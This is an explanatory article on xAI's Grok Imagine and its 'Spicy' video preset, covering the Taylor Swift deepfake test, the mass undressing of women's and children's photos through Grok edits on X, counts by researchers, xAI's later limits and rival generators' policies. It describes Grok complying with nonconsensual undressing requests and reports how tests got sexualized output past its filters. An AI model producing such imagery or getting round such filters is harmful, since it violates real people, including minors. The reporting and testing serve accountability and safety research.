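# Grok Imagine and its "spicy" mode: xAI's permissive image and video generator

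## What Grok Imagine is and what its spicy setting did at launch

Grok Imagine is an image and short-video generator from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. xAI also makes Grok, a chatbot released in November 2023 that runs in its own app and inside X, Musk's social network, formerly Twitter. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. When Grok Imagine reached paying users in August 2025, its video menu had a "Spicy" option that allowed sexually suggestive clips and partial nudity. Almost immediately, a reporter for the technology news site The Verge used it on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift and got a topless video without asking for nudity.

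A clip like that is a deepfake, meaning a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person doing or saying something they did not. If it is nude or sexual and the person never agreed to it, it is also nonconsensual intimate imagery, a term that also covers real private photographs. Nudification means using AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or near-nude one. It became the main complaint against Grok some months later, when users flooded X with edited photos of women.

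Sexual deepfakes of Swift had already spread across X in January 2024, before Grok could make pictures. Some of the posts collected 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours, according to Hawkinson (2025), in *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds*, and the White House press secretary called their spread "alarming". X replied at the time that it had a "zero-tolerance policy" towards such content, according to Ars Technica in *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025).

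Grok gained an image generator that August, which at first used Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs. It was lax about politicians but fairly strict about nudity. A writer for Fortune (2024) tried several times to get a nude image of Swift and received a modest, clothed picture each time. xAI added its own image model, Aurora, in December 2024, and in March 2025 it let users upload photos for Grok to alter. By the summer, several people had complained that strangers were using Grok to make explicit images of them. *Elon Musk's Grok Will Soon Allow Users to Make AI Videos* (Burga, 2025) reports that one of them was a young woman, Evie, whose selfies other users had sexualised, and that X responded by blocking certain phrases.

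The nudity in Grok Imagine was a change of direction that xAI staff announced in advance. In late July 2025 an employee, Mati Roy, wrote on X that the new videos "have a spicy mode that can do nudity". Roy also said the tool would make photorealistic videos of people, but later deleted both remarks, according to PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025). Together, the remarks suggested that the tool could make photorealistic nude videos of people. Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US anti-pornography group, told Burga before the release that nothing confirmed the tool would not make pornography resembling a recognisable person.

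### From a line of text to a moving picture

The product worked in two stages. First, the user typed or spoke a description, and the app returned a scrolling feed of still pictures. The user then opened one, tapped a button to make a video, and picked one of four presets, ready-made styles that save the user from writing instructions: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. The software animated the still and added sound. This second step is usually called image-to-video, and every Grok Imagine clip had to start from a picture, either one Grok had made or one in the user's own gallery, as Parisi (2025) explains in *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode*.

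The clips were more likely six seconds long, as Burga reports, than 15, the figure in MediaPost's *xAI Invites Grok Users To Create Not-Safe-For-Work Videos In Seconds*. Even the 1.0 version that followed in February 2026 went up to only 10 seconds, according to DeepLearning.AI's *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. The 15-second figure may come from Ars Technica, which wrote that the app converted a picture into a clip "in 15 seconds".

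Grok Imagine was available to subscribers to SuperGrok, the Grok app's $30-a-month paid tier, and Premium+, a paid tier of X. Most early reports describe an iPhone release, though Mashable (2025) also found the tool in the Android app, and by 8 August Parisi listed Grok's website and X alongside the phone app. xAI opened Grok Imagine to everyone on 7 August, according to a letter to US regulators from a coalition of advocacy groups, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). Social Media Today describes a more limited offer, free in the United States for a limited time.

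Sources disagree on the launch date. Consumer Federation of America gives Monday 4 August 2025, and Ars Technica gives Tuesday 5 August. MediaPost reports that Musk announced the feature on Sunday 3 August, and PetaPixel reproduces a user's post from that day about trying the Spicy option. Selected users had early access from the end of July. The release was probably staggered, with 4 August the best single date for subscribers in general.

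On 5 August, Musk posted that users had generated 14 million images on Monday, 4 August, and "over 20 million" that day, as Common Dreams' *Safeguards?* (2025) reports. Most news stories repeated the total of 34 million. That figure comes from the company's owner and counts only still images, so it doesn't show how many became videos or how many of those videos were spicy. A single prompt in The Verge's test returned more than 30 stills. If that was typical, the 34 million images came from roughly a million prompts.

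xAI has disclosed little about the model underneath. Parisi reported that Imagine replaced Aurora, which by that account xAI had retired in May 2025, but other descriptions of Grok still name Aurora as the source of its pictures. The training data matters more here, because a generator that can draw Swift from a name alone must have learned her face from somewhere. Consumer Federation of America notes that xAI does not disclose what its training set contains. The letter cites a study of a different, widely used image dataset, which found 102 million images of real people in it even after attempts to clean it, and infers that xAI's data probably includes many real people as well. That is a reasonable guess, though still a guess. Later releases include Video 1.5 in June 2026 and Image 2.0, on which iClarified reported that August in *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools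 for Grok* (2026).

### The Verge's test

Jess Weatherbed ran the test that made the tool notorious and described it in The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). Weatherbed asked for a picture of Taylor Swift celebrating at Coachella, a California music festival, "with the boys". Nothing in the request was sexual. The app returned more than 30 images, several of which already showed Swift in revealing clothes. Using the video tool for the first time, Weatherbed chose an image of Swift in a skirt and halter top, selected Spicy and confirmed a year of birth. The resulting clip showed Swift pulling off most of her clothes and dancing topless in front of a crowd.

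The same article reported several results that narrow the finding, but retellings often left them out. When Weatherbed directly asked the image generator for nude pictures of Swift or of people in general, it produced blank squares. The Spicy preset did not always produce nudity. From some of the other festival stills, it made clips in which Swift swayed or gestured suggestively at her clothes, though "several" ended with most of the clothing gone. The likeness was slightly off, as AI faces often are, but Weatherbed still found it recognisable. The generator also made photorealistic pictures of children and offered the Spicy option for them, but in all of Weatherbed's tests the option added only ordinary movement.

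The weak age check appeared once and asked for a year of birth without requiring proof. Weatherbed was using the app in the United Kingdom, where new rules were then forcing many sites to verify age. The Consumer Federation of America found that the phone version had the year 2000 already filled in, so a child who tapped onwards would pass as an adult. It also found that the web version had two buttons and highlighted the one for people over 18.

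### Where the nudity came in

The blank squares and the topless clip together suggest how the nudity got through. The still-image stage had a working safeguard (a technical measure that stops a generator from producing forbidden content) that blocked requests for nudity, but a clothed picture of Swift didn't trigger it. The video stage then added nudity to that picture. The user had picked a preset and written nothing further, so there was no new user text for a filter to examine, and whatever instruction told the video model to be "spicy" came from xAI.

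This is an inference from how the product behaved, since xAI has not published the design, but other results fit it. The video stage had some checks: some clips came back blurred or with a "moderated" notice, and pictures of children got harmless motion. There were also some filters on depictions of real people. Ars Technica noted that Grok apparently would not make Swift look overweight, and PetaPixel passed on a report that the tool would not depict a pregnant Donald Trump. But the tool seems to have lacked a dependable check for sexual clips of recognisable adults.

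xAI did guard one route. When Consumer Federation of America tested the tool on 11 August, the app did not offer Spicy for photographs that users uploaded. It still made nude videos from images that Grok had generated, which could look like specific real people, and this was six days after The Verge's article. The upload rule gave some protection to private people, whose faces the model had probably never learned by name. It did nothing for celebrities. The coalition also pointed out that xAI could lift the restriction at any moment.

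Ars Technica thought that further training would probably fix the Swift problem, but that it might be hard to make Grok distinguish an adult's legitimate request for spicy content from an illegal one. But Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mashable that there was "no technical reason" why xAI could not put safeguards on both the requests and the outputs, as other companies had. Farid's view seems stronger for famous people, because the app drew Swift only when the user typed her name, and rival video generators such as Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora already blocked public figures. Lookalikes of unknown people are a harder problem, so Ars Technica's caution has more force there.

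xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 2 January of that year, already told users not to engage in illegal activities, and its examples included "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". The same list covered violations of privacy and the sexualisation of children, and xAI promised to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the US clearing house for such reports. The policy did not define "pornographic", and Mashable argued that the product seemed "carefully calibrated" to exploit the difference between "pornographic" and "sexual". The policy also set rules for users, which fit Weatherbed's case badly. If the Swift clip broke the policy, the user had contributed only a festival picture and a menu selection, and xAI's own preset had supplied the rest. The company's current rules, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), keep the old line and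 add an explicit ban on undressing real people.

### What "without being asked" means

Weatherbed's text prompt did not ask for nudity, so the headlines saying that Grok had undressed Swift unprompted were literally right. But the prompt was not the only sign of what the user wanted, because Weatherbed had also chosen "Spicy" from a list that offered "Normal", and reported no nudity from the other presets. EPIC (2025), a US privacy group that signed the coalition's letter, adds that the option appeared only after a user had turned on a setting for adult content. Roy's posts had also already linked the word "spicy" to nudity, for anyone who had seen them.

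It is fair to say that the user asked for something racy involving a real person, and the software determined how explicit the result was. That is a weaker claim than some headlines made, but it is still serious. A user who wanted a flirtatious dance could end up with intimate imagery of a real woman, a kind of imagery that is a crime to publish under the Take It Down Act, a US law from May 2025. Swift had not agreed to any of it, and it makes no difference to her whether the nudity started with a typed word or a menu.

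### Other tests, and the difference between women and men

The entertainment news site Deadline repeated the test a few hours after The Verge published, to see whether xAI had fixed anything. *"Spicy" Deepfakes of Stars Like Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson* (Deadline, 2025) describes a request for a neutral scene, a star on a red carpet. With Johansson, the Spicy preset first returned a "Video moderated" notice, but on other stills from the same request it produced video of her likeness exposing her underwear. Deadline got similar clips of Sydney Sweeney, Jenna Ortega and Nicole Kidman, with likenesses of varying quality, while Timothée Chalamet and Nicolas Cage appeared shirtless, according to InsideHook's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Now Generating Deepfake Nudes of Celebrities*.

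Gizmodo, another technology site, made about two dozen videos of politicians, celebrities and technology executives. Some were blurred or blocked. In the rest, nearly all the women were bare above the waist, while the men mostly just took off their shirts, according to *Grok Imagine's image and video generation feature lets you create 18+ NSFW* (Rocky, 2025). The women included Melania Trump and Martha Washington, and the men included Barack Obama and Jeff Bezos.

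Results varied. Mashable found that the tool readily made suggestive clips but stopped short of nudity, and that the Spicy option vanished for some images. PetaPixel judged from users' posts that nudity was "slightly tricky" to get, though possible. Chance could explain some of this variation, because the same preset gave Weatherbed different outcomes on different stills. Changes to the software could also explain some of it. TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* (2025) reproduces a post in which Musk told users to expect an improved version of the app every few days. None of these outlets ran enough trials to estimate how often the setting produced nudity. Together they show that Weatherbed's clip was not a one-off, and that an ordinary subscriber could get something like it without much effort.

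Part of the gap between women and men may come from what counts as nudity. If the preset tended to remove clothing from the upper body, it would produce an unremarkable shirtless man and a topless woman. That cannot explain the whole gap, because some of the women were shown with much more than their tops removed. In Gizmodo's test, the late feminist writer Valerie Solanas appeared fully nude, and Ticong (2025), in *From Taylor to Scarlett*, reports that the disparity persisted when the prompts were identical. The samples are small, but the disparity runs in the same direction in all of them.

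Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC that this was "not misogyny by accident, it is by design", as quoted by Firstpost. The tests cannot show what anyone at xAI intended, because a video model whose training data held many more sexualised women than men could behave this way without anyone planning it. But xAI deliberately added spicy mode, and two dozen trial clips before the release would have been enough to reveal the pattern.

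## Mass undressing on X and the limits xAI added in 2026

In August 2025 the Spicy preset could not be used on uploaded photos, but in December xAI added image editing to X. Musk advertised the feature on 25 December. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes an "Edit image" icon on other people's pictures. The user typed a change, and Grok returned the altered version in seconds. The person who had posted the picture was not notified and could not opt out. Edits appeared as replies, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), and another button turned any photo into a short video.

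X's phone app had already offered similar editing since at least April 2025, as Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) notes, and the December change brought it to the web version. Users could also tag the chatbot's account, @Grok, under someone's photo and ask for a change, and the account would post the new picture publicly. Most of the figures for what followed come from these replies, because researchers could count them.

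In *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, a letter for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) objected that the Grok account now made intimate images of people on command in a public feed. The public posting matters as much as the editing, because someone using a separate app has to decide to share a picture, whereas on X, Grok posted it directly under the victim's own post.

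Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports that Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a New Year's Eve photo of herself in a red dress. The next day she saw users asking Grok to put her in a bikini and assumed it would refuse. It complied, and when she protested on X, other users asked for more explicit versions.

### Warnings from outside and inside the company

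Grok had been answering such requests since the spring. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, Maiberg (2025) reported on 6 May that users were replying to women's photos by asking Grok to remove their clothes, and getting back pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. Gizmodo added that Grok refused to make anyone entirely nude, and that the practice seemed to have first caught on in Kenya. xAI's safeguard therefore blocked full nudity but still let users undress women down to a bikini or lingerie, and much of what flooded X in the winter was the same kind of image.

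The Consumer Federation of America's coalition filed its call for an investigation on 14 August and announced it the next day in *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk’s Grok AI Tool* (2025). The letter warned that lifting the limit on real photos would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". This was a good prediction, although the coalition was worried about spicy videos in the Grok app and the deepfakes that followed were mostly still pictures on X.

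*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and accounts from more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymous. Two people told the Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two also said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

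The count of "two or three" covers only the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. X had separate staff for moderating posts. Coordination between the two companies may have mattered more than headcount, as X's safety teams found it hard to work out whom at xAI to contact. X typically caught CSAM by matching pictures against a database of known illegal images, which wouldn't automatically catch a newly generated one. Three of the senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, shortly before the edit button reached the web.

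One person who worked on Grok's image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone had been frequent since the spring, and estimated that the bot complied with about 90% of them. This is one worker's recollection rather than a measurement, but it suggests that people inside xAI could see the pattern months before it became a scandal. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. xAI has since tried to recruit more safety staff, including someone to build models that detect abusive content.

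### Counting the images

In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, about 14 times as many. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. The web button was already live for much of the first nine days, so it probably doesn't explain the increase by itself. Musk's posts likely triggered it, and imitation must have helped, because every public reply showed other users that the request worked.

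In an early count on Friday 2 January, Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok, around midday US Eastern time, and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, most of them aimed at young women. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, just over a quarter of the total. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so Reuters may have missed some that succeeded. The sample is useful for seeing what people were asking for, but ten minutes on one day is too little to estimate the scale reliably.

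*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers a larger sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated on X from 25 December to 1 January, collected without selecting for content. A Google vision model described each image. In 53% of them someone wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The collection was not exhaustive, though, and it ended just as the surge began. The "minimal attire" category is also broad and includes men in swimwear and people who never existed.

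Bouchaud's other dataset contains 50,000 posts that tagged Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok was not the author of the original post. The posts included ordinary questions as well as picture requests, so they can't be used to measure how many edits lacked consent, but they make it unlikely that most users were altering photos of themselves. Public figures appeared in 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers, unlike in the Swift case.

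Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, then analysed everything the Grok account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or roughly 160,000 over the day. The count covers a single day in the middle of the surge and combines images that were only suggestive with undressed ones.

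Conger and colleagues' estimate is close to Oh's. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and another to judge whether each picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualized images of women, which gives 1.8 million over the nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. Reuters' ten-minute count works out to fewer than 200 completed edits an hour. The trend was still growing on 2 January, and Reuters counted only bikini requests, but a gap this wide suggests that its review also missed a lot.

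A PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined a sample of roughly 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported. The sample is small, but it gives more direct evidence about consent than any of the image counts.

All these figures leave out what people made in private on Grok's own website and app, which was far more explicit. Wired reported on 7 January that AI Forensics had reviewed about 800 items recovered from them, and that almost 10% seemed to show very young people in photorealistic sexual scenes. The recovered items are not a random sample, so the percentage cannot be applied to all Grok Imagine output. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a later AI Forensics brief, describes a review of 2,000 user conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority of that content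 showed nudity or sexual activity, and AI Forensics reported suspected images of minors to the French authorities.

### From 101 images to 23,000

The most quoted numbers, 3 million sexualized images and 23,000 of children, come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results: 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualized, and 101 of these appeared to show children. CCDH then scaled the shares up to the whole:

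- 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 64.975%, and 64.975% of 4.62 million is about 3.0 million.
- 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505%, and 0.505% of 4.62 million is about 23,300.

(The published totals, 3,002,712 and 23,338, imply that CCDH used an unrounded figure of about 4.62 million.)

The sampling itself adds little error to the first number, roughly 30,000 images either way. The second number rests on only 101 pictures, so chance matters more, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000 images over the 11 days.

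Labelling is a bigger source of doubt. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify the images. According to Red Hot Cyber, the model scored 95% on F1, a measure that combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Reviewers then checked all the flagged images of children by hand, which would remove false alarms but not recover images the model had missed.

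CCDH defined "sexualized" broadly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the definition covered photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, as well as anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with pictures made from text alone. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that the report did not say how many of the images lacked consent. The broad definition also helps explain why CCDH got 65% and the Times 41%, since the Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure.

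The same definition means that 23,000 is not an estimate of CSAM, because CCDH's category includes a child in a swimsuit. One of its examples was a selfie a girl took before school, which a user had Grok change into a picture of her in a bikini. That is a serious abuse of the child, but whether it is CSAM depends on the country's law and on details such as the pose and what the picture emphasises. CCDH sorted the 101 images by what they showed, which doesn't determine whether they are CSAM. Some may well meet a legal test and others may not. On 15 January, 29% of the 101 images were still up on X.

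In The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, which runs a British hotline for reporting such imagery, said its analysts had found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13. Users of a dark web forum boasted of making it with Grok Imagine, and the foundation said it appeared to come from the tool. CCDH's count covers only X, so it would miss images that circulated on such a forum.

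Bouchaud found that 2% of the images in the sample, or about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. News reports often described all of these people as minors, although the category included those who appeared to be 18. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young.

### What xAI restricted and what still worked

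xAI's first responses changed little. On 2 January, Musk posted laughing emojis about the bikini edits, while xAI answered reports of sexualized images of children with the words "Legacy Media Lies". The Grok account did post that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reports. But that account is a chatbot, and its output is weak evidence of what anyone at the company knew or was doing. On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users and left the software alone.

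The first real restriction came on 9 January (the Times dates it to the 8th), when X began letting only paying subscribers request images from the Grok account. The limit did not cover X's separate edit button, and the standalone app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images generated on X before the limit and virtually all of them afterward, and complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". The complaint is partly fair, because subscribers could still request the same pictures, although payment makes a user easier to trace.

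On 14 January, the day Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", X announced two limits. Kapoor (2026) quotes the statement in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user, paying or not. X would also block users from *generating* images of real people in such clothes, but only where doing so is illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI promised a similar location-based block for the Grok app, and that users in the United States could still make the images in the app afterwards.

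The change had some effect on X. Conger and colleagues found that the account now largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal attire fell from about half to below 10%. It took its second measurement on 13 and 14 January, so much of the fall seems to have come before the announcement. xAI had probably switched on a filter by then, since a paywall reduces the number of images but has no obvious effect on the share that are sexual.

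The filter was unreliable. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) describes a test on 26 January using photos of a reporter who had agreed to it. Grok produced images of the reporter in a transparent bikini, both in the standalone app and for verified users on X, from Britain, the United States and Belgium. A test with one reporter's photos can't establish how often the filter failed, but X had said that it applied to everyone. xAI responded with what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies."

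Reuters published a larger test on 3 February 2026 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave Grok prompts designed to resemble real abuse. According to Malwarebytes, Grok made sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) five days later. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. With so few prompts, the drop between rounds could be chance. The percentages do not describe ordinary use, because the reporters were looking for failures, but they do show that telling Grok about the lack of consent often made no difference.

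The new limits may also have protected women better than men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the safeguards blocked some of the more obvious requests but remained "flimsy".

By 19 March, xAI had also limited Grok Imagine to paying subscribers on its own website and app, closing the free route that the January limit had left open. Like the January limit, this restricted who could use the tool, but it set no new limit on what subscribers could make. In April, X added Grok's editing to the screen where users write posts, which Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* (2026) contrasts with the earlier free-for-all in replies. X also gave people who post photos a way to block Grok edits, at least on the iPhone. AI Productivity describes it as a switch for each photo, off by default, with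 no setting for a whole account.

In June 2026, Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women five months after xAI's pledge, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. But researchers told Wired that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced undressing content. Both can be true, because a filter that catches more new requests can still miss some, and it doesn't remove images already online.

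Wired also found fully explicit Grok Imagine videos of women who appeared to be synthetic, and xAI said in its terms of service that the system may generate "sexual situations". It is unclear whether the video menu still has a preset called Spicy, but Grok Imagine was still producing adult material in June, some of it more explicit than the partial nudity the preset allowed at launch.

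## Permissive and restrictive rules for image generators compared

A company decides whether its image generator may show nude adults, whether it may show real people, and whether it may show real people nude, though arguments about Spicy mode often treat these as a single choice. Almost every company, including xAI, prohibits nude images of real people. Grok Imagine was unusual because it allowed both nude adults and real people.

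An image generator that blocks either nudity or images of Taylor Swift will rarely produce nude images of her. A company that allows both needs a filter that reliably blocks the combination, which Grok Imagine seems to have lacked at launch.

| Generator | Nude invented adults | Real people | Real people nude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine, August 2025 | Partial nudity in Spicy videos | Yes | No on paper, but Spicy mode made it |
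| Grok Imagine, 2026 | Yes | Yes, with limits | No, but the filters leak |
| Google's Veo and image models | No | Filter for famous people | No |
| OpenAI's image models | Blocked in practice | Yes, with limits | No |
| OpenAI's Sora (closed April 2026) | No | With consent | No |
| Midjourney | No | No offensive images of public figures | No |
| Open-weight models | Up to the user | Up to the user | Up to the user |

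### The written rules

Google's rules are among the strictest and have not changed since Spicy mode launched. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars nonconsensual intimate imagery and anything made for "pornography or sexual gratification", whoever it shows, though Google may allow exceptions for art, education and documentary work. For developers who use Veo, Google's video model, Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* list one filter for "sexual or suggestive content" and another for photorealistic images of prominent people. No listed filter is specific to private adults, so the sexual content filter is their main protection against nudification. Google also takes complaints from people whose likeness was generated or altered in its Gemini app without their consent, but a complaint does not count as a request to remove the image.

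OpenAI was looser about real people. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), which dates from two weeks before Spicy mode, required users to have explicit consent to edit a picture of a real person. But the image generator would often draw a public figure from a text description, unless that person had filled in a form to opt out. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, ban "non-consensual intimate content" and any use of a person's likeness without consent that could pass for real. They contain no general ban on adult nudity, but OpenAI's image filters still treat sexual content as a violation. This makes the product stricter than OpenAI's published rules, unlike Grok Imagine at launch, which allowed more than xAI's rules did.

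Sora, OpenAI's video app, went furthest on consent. When OpenAI launched the second version in autumn 2025, it restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people, according to its *Sora 2* safety document. Users could instead record their own likeness as a "character", choose who could use it, withdraw it at any time, and see and delete every video that included it, even other people's drafts. By March 2026 users could also animate photos of friends and family after declaring that they had consent, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI relied on the user's word for this but applied stricter filters to these videos. It closed Sora on 26 April 2026.

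The *Community Guidelines* of Midjourney, an image generator, tell users to avoid nudity and "sexualized imagery", and prohibit offensive images of public figures. The wording was nearly the same in April 2024. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are at the other extreme. Their developers can attach conditions to a licence but can't check what a user makes on a home computer.

SpaceXSI has added a ban on undressing real people to its rules. The ban also covers any other edit that shows them in an "intimate or sexual context", so it would apply to many of the bikini edits. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, first recorded the clause in July 2026, though SpaceXSI may have added it earlier.

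### What the filters do

A ban on nudity does not cover images of people in bikinis. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites Wired's finding that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. The rules of xAI's rivals did not fully prevent the kind of abuse that spread widely on X.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an automated test of the company's filters, using prompts written to produce forbidden images. For sexual content, the main model let a forbidden image through for 0.52% of prompts, a second version for 1.04%, and the previous model for 2.07%. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts with one, two and four failures, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. OpenAI also wrote and graded the test itself. The results can't be compared directly with the 82% and 67% that Reuters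 found for Grok, because the prompts were different.

The same test shows how much a model's safety depends on the filters around it. The main OpenAI model produced a harmless picture for only about 10% of sexual prompts, and the safeguards blocked nearly all the rest. Across all categories, 77% of prompts led to a harmless picture. Companies can keep such safeguards on their own servers, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave them out.

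Outside experts rate Grok well below its competitors. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike" any other AI image-altering service. In June 2026, after xAI added its new filters, the deepfake researcher Henry Ajder said Grok still didn't meet the standard of other mainstream tools, according to International Business Times UK.

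### The case for allowing nudity

The best argument for a permissive generator is that a nude picture of an invented adult exposes no identifiable person, and adults in many countries may legally write, paint, film and watch erotic scenes. On this view, a software company has no more reason to forbid such pictures than a paint manufacturer has. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position in October 2025 when he announced erotica for adult ChatGPT users. He said that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). xAI has also made a free-speech claim in court.

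Strict filters also block harmless work. In *Request for Allowlist*, a post on Google's developer forum, the video company CineMake.ai complained that Veo's celebrity filter kept rejecting characters its users had invented. In *Content Policies are downright crippling!*, a user of OpenAI's forum complained that ChatGPT had refused to draw board-game figures of a battle-worn survivor in ragged clothes. That prompt described the survivor as a "girl", however, so caution about the torn clothing might have been reasonable. Both complaints come from unhappy customers and can't show how often the filters are wrong.

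Musk stated xAI's position most precisely on 14 January 2026. He wrote that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow the upper-body nudity seen in American R-rated films, but only of imaginary adults, and that the limits would vary with each country's laws. The rule is defensible, and it would have ruled out the Swift clip. Wired's findings in June show that Grok has gone beyond it for both real and synthetic women.

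The comparison with films is imperfect because a film producer knows who the actors are, how old they are and whether they agreed to the scene, while a generator has to infer from a prompt and pixels whether a person is imaginary and adult.

A permissive service also has to verify that the viewer is an adult. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Grok with accounts for ages 13 to 17 and found that the website did not check age, while the phone app relied on the age users reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified about one user in ten.

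That error rate was one of several reasons OpenAI delayed its adult mode twice and shelved it in March 2026. The plan covered sexually explicit conversations, a more limited step than Spicy mode. Advisers worried about unhealthy emotional attachment, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that Grok's scandal had also alarmed investors. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no release date.

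### How much of Grok's use is sexual

xAI had a commercial reason to choose differently. In June 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, a figure that Bell (2026), in *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*, and many others repeated. The passage that Gruber (2026) quotes gives its origin: two recent xAI employees estimated it. It includes adult role-play chats as well as pornographic pictures and videos, so it isn't a figure for Grok Imagine alone. "Traffic" could also mean users, requests or computing time, which would give quite different shares.

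Two insiders may well know roughly what their product is used for, and their estimate fits the popularity of porn on forums for Grok users. But it is still only an estimate, and it doesn't show how much of the content depicts people without their consent, because a fictional role-play and a deepfake of a classmate would both count.

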